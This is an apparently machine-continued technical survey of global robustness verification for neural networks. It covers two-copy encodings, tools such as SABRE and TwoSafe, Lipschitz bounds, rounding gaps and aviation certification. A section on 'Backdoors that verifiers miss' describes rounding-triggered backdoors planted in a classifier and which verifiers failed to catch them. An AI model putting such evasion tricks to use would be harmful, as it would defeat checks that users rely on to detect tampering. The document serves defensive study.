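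The combined network is twice as large as the original, so for an ACAS Xu network it has 10 inputs and 600 ReLU units. In the example network, three of the four units are undecided over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so one copy has at most 2³ = 8 combinations of states and two copies have at most 2⁶ = 64. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that an exact solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided units, and that encoding the network twice doubles the exponent.

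### Bounding the difference

With ε = 0.01, the largest change in the example network's output is 0.502, between the inputs 0.495 and 0.505. How close a tool gets to this figure depends on whether it tracks the link between the copies. The table shows two interval arithmetic calculations over the whole domain. The first bounds each copy separately, and the second bounds how far each unit's output can differ between the copies.

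| Term | Value in one copy | Difference between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2·ReLU(x) | 0 to 0.2 | −0.002 to 0.002 |
| 100·ReLU(x − 0.500) | 0 to 50 | −1 to 1 |
| −200·ReLU(x − 0.505) | −99 to 0 | −2 to 2 |
| 100·ReLU(x − 0.510) | 0 to 49 | −1 to 1 |
| Total | −99 to 99.2 | −4.002 to 4.002 |

If one copy can output 99.2 and the other −99, their outputs can differ by up to 198.2. The calculation doesn't use ε, so this bound would be the same for ε = 0.0001. The second column gives a bound of 4.002. The inputs differ by at most 0.01, so each unit's total also differs by at most 0.01, and a ReLU never increases a difference.

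Linear bounds are tighter still. Let h be a unit's total in the first copy and h + Δh its total in the second. The change in the unit's output is

Δz = ReLU(h + Δh) − ReLU(h).

For any h, this change lies between 0 and Δh. If Δh can range from l ≤ 0 to u ≥ 0, with l < u, then

l·(u − Δh)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u·(Δh − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −0.01 and u = 0.01, so Δz lies within 0.005 of Δh/2. All the units in the example network have the same Δh, because each total is x minus a constant. The first unit is always active, so its change is exactly Δh. The other three have weights of 100, −200 and 100, so their Δh/2 terms cancel. This gives an upper bound on the change in output of 0.2·0.01 + 400·0.005 = 2.002, which is half the interval bound but four times the true value.

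### From Reluplex to interleaved copies

The two-copy query goes back to Reluplex. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) describes how Katz and colleagues linked the copies only at the inputs and outputs. An exact solver can find the largest output change from such a query, but a method based on bounds loses the connection between the copies in the hidden layers.

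Wang and colleagues therefore add a variable for the difference at every hidden unit and apply the linear bounds given above. They illustrate the effect with a network of two inputs between −1 and 1:

ReLU(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂).

If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. Linear bounds give a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for the output change with links only at the ends, and −0.275 to 0.275 with links at every unit.

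For larger networks, the method works through a few layers at a time and encodes some of the units exactly. The user supplies the network, a box-shaped domain and ε, and the method returns a δ that is guaranteed to be large enough. (Wang and colleagues swap the two letters.) They tested the method on small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001.

| Hidden units | Reluplex | Exact mixed-integer program | Interleaved copies | True δ | Proved δ |
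|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

Doubling the number of units from 8 to 16 increased Reluplex's running time from two seconds to eight hours. The interleaved method finished on all five networks. Its bound was 13 to 40 per cent too high where the true value is known.

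With ε = 2/255, it also produced bounds for three handwritten-digit classifiers with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden units, taking 3.3 to 4.8 hours for each. No exact value is available for comparison. For the two scores per network that Wang and colleagues list, the proved δ was 1.7 to 2.9 times the largest change that an attack on the dataset's images could produce, and the true value lies between the two.

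Whether such a δ is small enough depends on what the output is for. In a simulated cruise-control system, a network estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image of 24 by 48 pixels. Wang and colleagues proved that changing every pixel value by up to 2/255 changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. They added 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error, giving a total error of 0.1298. A separate analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the total is at most 0.14.

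0.0730 is the largest error on a dataset, so half of this argument relies on examples. If the network's ordinary error reached 0.09 on an image outside the dataset, the total could exceed 0.14. The total never exceeded 0.14 in more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with image changes of up to 2/255. About 17 per cent of the simulations reached an unsafe state when the changes were as large as 10/255.

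### VHAGaR and the smallest safe lead

Checking whether the label stays the same requires a different query. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, handles the open-ended form of their property, where the goal is to find the smallest safe lead of the top class. The user supplies the classifier, a class and a type of change, such as a brightness shift or a black square over part of the image. The domain is every possible image, including noise.

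A mixed-integer solver cannot minimise the lead under a condition that must hold for every input, so VHAGaR instead finds the largest lead at which a permitted change to some input alters the label. The two answers differ only by the smallest step between numbers that the computer can represent.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the largest lead at which a violation exists. It raises the lower limit when it finds a violation with a larger lead, and reduces the upper limit when it proves that no violation exists above some lead. A user can stop the solver at any time and keep both limits. If they are 8 and 10, every input with a lead above 10 is safe, at least one input with a lead of 8 is not, and the leads in between are undecided.

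Two additions make the search faster. The first uses dependencies between the copies. In one of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's examples, the change blackens one pixel of a 4 by 4 image. Three of the four units in the first layer do not receive that pixel, so they must have the same state in both copies. The solver then decides nine on-off variables instead of twelve.

The second addition is an attack that raises the lower limit early. Unlike an ordinary attack, which alters a given input, this one starts from a set of inputs with a wide range of leads and adjusts the inputs and the changes to them together, searching for a high lead that a change can still overturn. VHAGaR passes the result to the solver, along with suggested states for many of the units.

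For a network with 540 units and a change that blackens part of the image, the limits met after 72 seconds. Without the two additions, they were still far apart after ten minutes. Across several image classifiers with a three-hour timeout, the average gap between the limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The gaps are measured in raw scores, so their practical size depends on the network.

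In these experiments, relying on samples would have made the classifiers look much safer than they were. VHAGaR's lower limits were on average 9.2 times as high as those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as high as those from random images.

### RaVeN and SABRE

RaVeN, a tool from 2024, works with scores and tolerances again. It takes a network, a box, ε and δ, and bounds the differences layer by layer. Fukuda and colleagues explain that it also uses what is known about whether each unit is active in the two copies. The output difference is zero if a unit is inactive in both, and the difference passes through unchanged if the unit is active in both. The linear bounds given earlier are needed only when the states are uncertain.

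RaVeN is sound, but it makes only one pass, so its result is often inconclusive. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues presented in 2026, uses branch and bound to handle those cases. It splits on whether a unit's total is higher in the first copy or the second, rather than on whether the unit is active, as ordinary branch and bound does. It chooses the unit by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the final bound. In a small example from the paper, splitting on one unit's state bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference at the same unit bounds it between −0.067 and 0.15.

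The tests covered 817 problems. In the following table, SABRE's column counts only problems that RaVeN had left open.

| Set | Units | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
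| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |
| All | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 39% |

The time limit was 7 minutes per problem for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for handwritten digits, and 30 minutes to 2 hours for the other two sets. On ACAS Xu, RaVeN averaged about 3 seconds and SABRE about 86 seconds.

These shares are hard to turn into a statement about stability. For ACAS Xu, ε is 0.1 on the rescaled axes, which allows a change of about 6,000 feet in distance and 36 degrees in each angle. Fukuda and colleagues do not list the values of δ, so the results do not show how small an output change the tool could guarantee. For the image sets, the domain is a small box that extends between 2/256 and 12/256 in each direction around one image, and ε is between 1/256 and 3/256. Those proofs cover every pair in the box, but only near that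 one image, as an ordinary check around a test image does.

Two variants that split on the states of single units added only 12 and 9 ACAS Xu problems, compared with SABRE's 67. On CIFAR-10, they added 28 and 31, compared with SABRE's 23. Their advantage came from the smallest ε. At 1/256 they each added 16 problems and SABRE added 5, but at 3/256 they each added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this advantage to the large number of undecided units in the CIFAR-10 network, where each split on a difference achieves little if the differences are already small.

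### Why SABRE remains incomplete

Splitting on the states of units eventually makes both copies linear, but splitting on differences does not. If a split restricts Δh to values of at least 0, the change in the unit's output can still be anything from 0 to Δh, depending on h. A tool can therefore split on the sign of every difference and still have only an approximate bound.

In the example network, all units have the same Δh, so there are only two cases. If Δh is positive, then in the worst combination the bounds allow, the second and fourth units change by the full 0.01 and the third does not change. The output then rises by 0.002 + 1 + 1 = 2.002, the same bound as before the split. No real pair of inputs behaves like this, because the fourth unit becomes active only after the third. Further splits on differences cannot rule it out, so a tool that used only these splits could never prove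 δ = 1 over the whole domain, although the true maximum is 0.502.

When a bound exceeds δ, the solver also returns the pair of inputs that appears to cause the violation. SABRE then runs the actual network on both. The pair is a real counterexample if:

- both inputs lie in the domain;
- they are at most ε apart;
- their outputs differ by more than δ.

Suppose δ is 1 and the solver returns the inputs 0.500 and 0.510. The network outputs 0.100 and 0.102 for them, so this is a false alarm and the tool has to keep splitting. If δ is 0.05 and the solver returns the inputs 0.495 and 0.505, the outputs differ by 0.502 and the property is false.

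### Differential zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues developed the tool TwoSafe in 2026 to check labels with a confidence condition. It computes one zonotope for each copy of the network and a third for the difference between them. The user supplies the network, a box, a tolerance ε for each input and a confidence threshold, but no δ, because the property requires equal labels.

The starting shape has to contain every pair at most ε apart and, ideally, no others. On the interval from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, TwoSafe writes the two inputs as

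x = 0.5 + 0.495e₀ + 0.005e₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.495e₀ + 0.005e₂,

where e₀, e₁ and e₂ can each be any number from −1 to 1. The shared variable e₀ moves both inputs together, and the other two move them apart by at most 0.01. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that this form covers exactly the right pairs.

TwoSafe splits the range of a variable such as e₀ rather than the input interval, because cutting the interval would separate nearby inputs on either side of the cut. The two halves then cover inputs from 0 to 0.505 and from 0.495 to 1. They overlap by ε, so every pair of nearby inputs lies in at least one half.

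After computing the shapes, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different labels to check whether the two copies could output them with enough confidence. If no pair is possible, TwoSafe has proved the property for that part. It checks any apparent violation by running the network.

The table lists the thresholds for which TwoSafe found a proof within two hours. The one-sided property requires confidence on the first input only, and the symmetric property requires it on both.

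| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | One-sided | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school data | 4 | 7 | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classifier at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9, 0.99 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.99 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9, 0.99 |

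TwoSafe proved the one-sided property for 12 of the 20 combinations of network, ε and threshold. It proved the symmetric property for 15 and refuted it for one, the activity network at ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6. The earlier method Athavale and colleagues published in 2024 handled at most 15 ReLU units. On the particle classifier, it mostly reported violations, and a manual check showed that the ones contradicting a TwoSafe proof were false alarms.

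The activity recognition result is the most striking, because the domain is the full range of all 561 inputs and the one-sided proofs at ε = 0.001 took only one to three seconds. The network's training may have made this possible, because it penalised large weights in a way that drives many of them to zero, which tends to make verification easier.

The ACAS Xu result covers much less. Its domain is the region of property 1, where the intruder is distant and slow and the ownship is fast. This region is about 1/5,000 of the full box by volume, and ε = 0.001 corresponds to about 60 feet of distance. Even so, the one-sided proof took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7. A higher threshold makes the proof easier by excluding more inputs, so the proof at 0.99 may apply to few inputs.

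### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant covers every value of ε at once. It is the smallest number K such that, for all x and x′ in the domain,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖.

K is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Knowing K, or an upper bound on it, is enough to guarantee δ = K·ε for any ε.

The example network is steepest between 0.500 and 0.505, where its slope is 0.2 + 100 = 100.2, so K = 100.2. A quicker calculation measures the weights in each layer and multiplies the results. With the maximum norm, a layer's measure is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any of its units. This is 1 for the hidden layer and 0.2 + 100 + 200 + 100 = 400.2 for the output layer, so the product is 400.2. The two figures give the following values of δ.

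| ε | True largest change | δ from K = 100.2 | δ from the product, 400.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1002 | 0.1002 | 0.4002 |
| 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 2.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 1.002 | 4.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.520 | 10.02 | 40.02 |

The true constant gives an exact result up to ε = 0.005, the width of the steepest part. For larger ε it overestimates, because the output does not keep rising at the same rate. To guarantee the tolerance of δ = 0.05 used earlier, ε must be at most about 0.0005 with the true constant and 0.000125 with the product. At ε = 0.01, the product gives the same 4.002 as interval arithmetic on the differences, because both calculations let every unit change by the full amount in the least favourable direction.

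Finding K exactly for a ReLU network is a hard search problem in general, so developers usually estimate it. The estimates fall on different sides of the true value:

- Any pair of inputs gives a lower bound. The true δ of 0.0583 at ε = 0.001 in Wang and colleagues' smallest network shows that its constant is at least 58.3.
- Slopes at sampled points also give a lower bound. In the example network, 300 random points have a 5 per cent chance of all missing the spike, in which case the estimate is 0.2.
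- The product over the layers gives an upper bound and takes very little computation, but it tends to become looser with each additional layer.
- Bounds on the slope give a tighter upper bound. In a ReLU network, the slope depends only on which units are active, so a tool can treat each undecided unit as a switch between 0 and 1.

In the example network, the last of these methods expresses the slope as 0.2 + 100a − 200b + 100c, with a, b and c between 0 and 1. The slope therefore lies between −199.8 and 200.2, which reduces the upper bound on K from 400.2 to 200.2. A slope of 200.2 would require the second and fourth units to be active and the third inactive, the same impossible combination that limits SABRE. Splitting on the states of the units rules out this combination and leaves slopes of 0.2, 100.2 and −99.8, so the exact constant is 100.2.

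Only an upper bound can support a stability claim. A single constant for the whole domain is also crude, since the example network's slope is 0.2 on 99 per cent of its domain. Computing a separate bound for each region keeps that information but requires dividing the domain again.

### Networks built to have a small constant

Developers can also limit the constant during training. One way is to rescale each layer's weights so that the layer never enlarges a difference, which keeps the constant of the whole network at or below 1. Another is to penalise a large product bound in the training objective. Either way, the guarantee applies to every pair in the domain and requires a short calculation instead of a search.

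A classifier's stability guarantee depends on the top class's lead divided by the Lipschitz constant, because rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor. If each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most K and the top score exceeds the next highest by m, the predicted label cannot change when the input moves by less than m/(2K). With m = 4 and K = 1, that distance is 2.

Limiting each layer can also exclude functions that meet the overall limit. The absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a constant of 1, but the product over its layers is 2, so its weights break a rule that the product be at most 1. Under that rule, the best approximation these two units can give between −1 and 1 is 0.5·|x| + 0.25, which is off by 0.25 at both ends and at 0. Replacing the ReLUs with a unit that outputs the larger of two totals avoids the problem, because the larger of x and −x is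 |x|.

How much accuracy real networks lose depends on how large a change to the input they must withstand. Ordinary networks label about 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but without a guarantee. Leino and colleagues' network both labelled correctly and certified 63 per cent. It may also label some of the other digits correctly without being able to certify them, so the difference is not necessarily all lost accuracy.

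### Choosing between pairs and cells

For scores in a domain with few inputs, cells often give tighter results. For example, 99 overlapping cells of width 0.02, each starting 0.01 after the previous one, cover the interval from 0 to 1. Every pair of inputs at most 0.01 apart lies in one of them, as with the shifted grids used for ACAS Xu. The largest variation of the example network's output within any cell is 0.503, almost the true maximum of 0.502. Linear bounds without splitting the cells further give about 1.25, still below the 2.002 from tracking differences over the whole domain.

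Checking each cell also shows where the property fails. In 97 of the 99 cells, the output varies by 0.004, well below the tolerance of 0.05. The other two contain the spike. A two-copy query over the whole domain would return one violating pair and no information about the rest of the domain.

However, cells can overestimate how much the output changes, because they also compare inputs that are more than ε apart. For f(x) = x and ε = 0.01, the output varies by 0.02 in each cell, twice the true limit, whereas tracking the difference gives exactly 0.01. With many input variables, there are also too many cells to check. Halving the range of each of the activity network's 561 input variables would make 2⁵⁶¹ cells, so a grid could not practically replace TwoSafe's proofs.

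In regions where only one label is expected, checking labels cell by cell is better than comparing pairs, because proving the same label in every cell already covers all the pairs. The MathWorks label check took 16 seconds for a whole ACAS Xu domain, although it left most cells undecided, while TwoSafe took minutes to hours for a five-thousandth of the volume. The two tools check different properties, so their times are not directly comparable, but a developer who only needs to prove "clear of conflict" at long range has no reason to use the slower method. Pairwise proof is necessary near the boundaries between labels, where a criterion has to distinguish confident changes of label from unavoidable ones.

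Global verifiers, which cover every pair of nearby inputs, cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025). The paper adds that developers commonly estimate global robustness from local checks around a set of inputs instead. These estimates help developers compare networks.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by first using single-run bounds in overlapping cells, then running two-copy queries only in the cells that remain undecided. Suppose the tolerance for the example network were 0.5025. The property would then be true, but the output varies by 0.503 in the cell from 0.49 to 0.51, so even an exact calculation of that range could not prove it. An exact two-copy query could prove the property in that cell because it excludes pairs more than 0.01 apart.

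## From the verified model to the running system

Nearly all the proofs described so far concern a function over the real numbers, where every sum and product is exact. A deployed network runs on a processor that rounds most results, often with weights compressed to save memory. If the network controls a machine, its outputs also affect its next inputs. A developer has to account for each of these differences before applying a proof to the running system.

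### How rounding changes the output

A computer stores a floating-point number as a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format has 24 such digits and the 64-bit format has 53. With 24 digits, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, and the usual rounding rule returns it to 16,777,216. The order of addition therefore changes the total:

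- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216.
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

Every unit in a network adds up a list of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, this order can vary from one run to the next.

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Szász (2025) shows that this is not enough, using a 64-bit version of this sum, 2⁵³ + 1 + 1. If the verifier adds the two ones first, both of its limits are exactly 2⁵³ + 2. A processor that adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time returns 2⁵³, which lies outside those limits. The limits are valid for the real-number function but not for the program. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the "implementation gap".

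The differences are usually tiny. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the example network's output by less than 0.0001 anywhere between 0 and 1. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, can change the output far more. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) note that quantisation saves power, memory and computing time but can change how the network classifies some inputs.

Suppose a developer rounds the three thresholds in the example network (0.500, 0.505 and 0.510) to multiples of 1/256 so that each fits in eight bits. They become 0.5000, 0.5039 and 0.5117. Each changes by less than 0.002, but the three terms that used to cancel beyond the spike now leave a remainder of −0.39.

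| | Original | Rounded thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output | 0.601 | 0.491 |
| Lowest output | 0 | −0.288 |
| Output at x = 1 | 0.200 | −0.191 |
| Largest change between inputs at most 0.01 apart | 0.502 | 0.780 |

A proof that the output never falls below 0 is valid for the original network, but the claim is false for the compressed one. The claim that the output never exceeds 0.5 is true only for the compressed network.

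### Backdoors that verifiers miss

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. To test for practical soundness, they planted backdoors (hidden harmful behaviour) in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier labels 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive, and 0.11 per cent when it is active.

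Rounding triggers the backdoors. In the simplest one, a unit computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the rest of the network uses the result as a switch. Three others depend on the order of addition. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts 2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the total is 0.

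The networks ran in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor (ordinary and graphics) and two batch sizes (one and ten images). Of the order-based backdoors, the first was active in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the first was active for single images but not for batches of ten.

Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, then checked the robustness of the rigged networks around 100 test images. In the table, "found" means the verifier reported no proof of robustness for any of the images, and "missed" means it reported at least one.

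| Verifiers | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three configurations of β-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

The verifiers missed the backdoor in 26 of the 40 combinations. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the "Order 2" column to luck, because none of those methods is guaranteed to cover every order.

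Ten of the 26 misses involve the third of the order-based backdoors, which was never active in the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard. All the networks were deliberately rigged, so the results do not show how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. The results matter most when a developer obtains a network from someone else and relies on verification to detect tampering.

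### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is for the verifier to repeat the deployed calculation exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed system always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule as that system. The developer has to keep the processor, library and batch size unchanged, and may lose some of the speed of parallel computation. The proof applies only to that set-up, so even a library update can invalidate it.

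A verifier can instead allow for every possible order. A standard result in numerical analysis says that, whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n terms t₁, …, tₙ is at most about

(n − 1)·u·(|t₁| + … + |tₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for the 32-bit format and 2⁻⁵³ for the 64-bit format. For the 514 terms in the hardest trigger, this comes to about 1,026. The range around the exact value of 512 then includes 0, so a verifier that used this bound could not rule out the harmful behaviour and would have to withhold its proof.

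This bound takes little computation but can be very loose. In a 16-bit format with 11 binary digits, u is 2⁻¹¹, so for 2,049 terms the bound equals the sum of their absolute values. The errors also carry over from layer to layer. A tighter bound would require finding the worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, and they prove that sorting the terms by size does not always find it.

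Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integers give the same total in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 130,000 products of two 8-bit numbers. The tool then verifies the quantised network itself. However, the network's output changes in small jumps, and an exact encoding generally needs an integer variable for every unit that rounds, not only for undecided ReLUs. For an ACAS Xu network, that could mean 300 integer variables in every region query. Each change in the number of bits also produces a new network to verify.

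A developer who already has a method for verifying the real-number function can still use it for the deployed program by proving a stricter tolerance. If the deployed output is always within η of the exact one, two deployed outputs can differ by at most 2η more than the exact outputs do. Proving a tolerance of δ − 2η for the function therefore guarantees δ for the program. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.0001, the tolerance to prove is 0.0498. If the output is a label, the proof must show that the winning score leads by more than 2η.

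The stricter tolerance may leave more cells undecided. The developer also needs a proved upper bound on η over the whole domain, and comparing the two versions on test inputs gives only a lower bound. The approach fails if η is large enough to make δ − 2η negative, as it is in the example network, where the rounded thresholds give an η of 0.39.

All these remedies depend on the verifier working correctly. Szász and colleagues also tried an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits numerical errors inside verifiers. It misled three of the eight configurations that produced a result, all of which use numerical optimisation.

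A proof certificate guards against such errors. It is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the claim that the example network's output stays at or below 0.7 between x = 0.500 and x = 0.510, the certificate could consist of two cases:

- If x ≤ 0.505, the output is 100.2x − 50. Multiplying x ≤ 0.505 by 100.2 shows that the output is at most 0.601.
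- If x ≥ 0.505, the output is 51 − 99.8x. Multiplying x ≥ 0.505 by 99.8 shows that the output is again at most 0.601.

The checking program confirms that the cases cover the region and repeats the multiplications with exact fractions. It does not need to search, so its code can be short enough for people to inspect. Marabou has an option to produce such certificates.

A certificate needs an entry for every finished branch of the search, so a long search produces a large file, and recording the reasoning slows the verifier down. A certificate for the real-number function also does not expose backdoors triggered by rounding, because rounding happens only in the program.

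### What to recheck after a change

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers robustness over a network's life cycle, from design to operation, and treats deployment as a separate stage. The draft companion standard on statistical methods refers to that clause for two changes that can occur at deployment: a change of arithmetic and a reordering of numerical expressions. ISO/IEC recommend checking that neither change makes the network violate its validation thresholds.

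For a stability criterion, the work depends on which part of the proof the change affects.

| Change | What no longer holds | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | every proof about the old weights | the property over the whole domain |
| Compression | every proof about the old weights, unless a proved margin covers the difference | the compressed network, or the limit on η |
| New processor, library or batch size | the limit on rounding error | the limit on η; the proof for the real-number function remains valid |
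| New sensor or input scaling | the translation from physical units | the edges of the domain, and any inputs that the old proof did not cover |
| New operating conditions | the match between the domain and real inputs | the domain statement, the expected answers and the checks on inputs during operation |

Even brief retraining requires new proofs. A half-per-cent change to one weight in the example network, from −200 to −199, raises the output at x = 1 from 0.2 to 0.695. The developer can save time by first running the new network on old counterexamples and by reusing the old division into cells, but has to recompute the verdict for each cell.

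The draft requires developers to regularly collect data that represent current use during operation and test the network against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. If a network continues to learn, ISO/IEC require an assessment on both the old and the new data. Every update also creates a new function, so any proof covering the whole domain no longer applies. A re-evaluation has to repeat the original validation and document how the network and its domain have changed.

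### Safety over many steps

A network can meet a stability criterion and still cause an accident. Suppose a car is 10.1 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared removes the speed difference within 10 metres. If the criterion allows the network's command to differ from the correct one by up to 0.1, the car may brake at 4.9 instead. It then needs 10.2 metres, so it hits the car in front.

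Feedback can also make small errors grow. Suppose each output error adds 0.05 to a vehicle's deviation from its path, and the physics of the vehicle increases the existing deviation by 10 per cent at each step. After 50 steps, the deviation is about 58. If the physics instead reduces the existing deviation by 10 per cent at each step, the deviation never exceeds 0.5. The network's error is the same in both cases, so a proof about the network alone cannot distinguish them.

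The ACAS Xu networks have an additional form of feedback, because the previous advisory determines which network runs next. Suppose an aircraft flying at 500 feet per second receives "weak left" and "weak right" in alternate seconds. Either turn might avoid the intruder if the aircraft kept to it, but after 20 seconds of alternating, the aircraft has moved only about 130 feet sideways, compared with about 2,560 feet if the advisory had stayed "weak left".

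A reachability criterion addresses this by covering the network and its environment together. It requires a set of starting states and a model of how each action affects the next state. ISO/IEC add that formal methods can also identify the starting states from which the system meets the criterion.

Many tools for this task follow the system for a limited time only, often seconds instead of minutes or hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that the safety of a cruise-control system must not depend on the length of the trip. Their method gives guarantees for unlimited time in three steps:

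1. Start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that following it never leads to a collision.
2. Find an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the system never leaves while it follows the envelope.
3. Prove that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant set.

In the braking example, suppose the network issues a new command once a second. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car would cover 10 metres before the next command and then need another 10 metres to brake, so the envelope would allow it to keep its speed for that second only if it is at least 20 metres away.

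The third step is a property of single inputs over a whole domain, so a region-based tool can check it once the method has split the curved constraints into linear ones. The property must hold everywhere in the invariant set, because a single forbidden action could take the system out of the set, where the safety argument no longer applies.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for the vertical part of ACAS X, which advise pilots to climb or descend. In some scenarios, they proved that the system stays free of collisions for unlimited time. In others, the system was unsafe, and the method listed all the regions that contain counterexamples. Christensen and colleagues mention earlier work that proved closed-loop avoidance properties for the simplified systems HCAS and VCAS. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because closed-loop results depend on the starting states,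 the time limit and the assumed behaviour of both aircraft. If a pilot reacts more slowly than assumed, the proof does not apply.

### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, set out its expectations in a concept paper, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024. Christensen and colleagues summarise these as requiring applicants to have evidence that a network is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain, including rare and extreme cases. They add that statistical testing alone is not enough.

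Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe objectives that require applicants to measure performance on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05), provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation (LM-04) and show that moving from the training environment to the aircraft does not degrade the network (LM-06). If the platform changes later, an impact analysis determines which objectives need reassessment.

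In its guidance, EASA thus asks for stability over the whole domain but does not require a proof. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance, and applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to identify concrete means of compliance.

The guidance also has a limited scope. In aviation, each component has an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, with A the most demanding. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially reject applications with machine learning in components at level A or B. A network that gives collision-avoidance advisories would probably be at one of these levels.

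EASA's rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, is meant to turn such guidance into rules, as the EU's AI Act requires. Until then, the agency handles early applications through special conditions based on the concept paper. As Bezzecchi and colleagues described it before the end of 2025, this rulemaking does not require a domain-wide proof.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has approved a method of compliance for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as sensitivity to input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. An applicant could offer a domain-wide proof as evidence, but the FAA does not require one.

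Both authorities are helping to develop a joint standard for machine learning in aviation with the European aviation standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. However, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

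The standard's first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses on the development process instead of the deployed system. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov predicts that formal methods will "play a large role" in safety assurance. For now this is a suggestion, since the standard is not final. Local proofs could be enough under the definition of stability in the outline Cofer presented.

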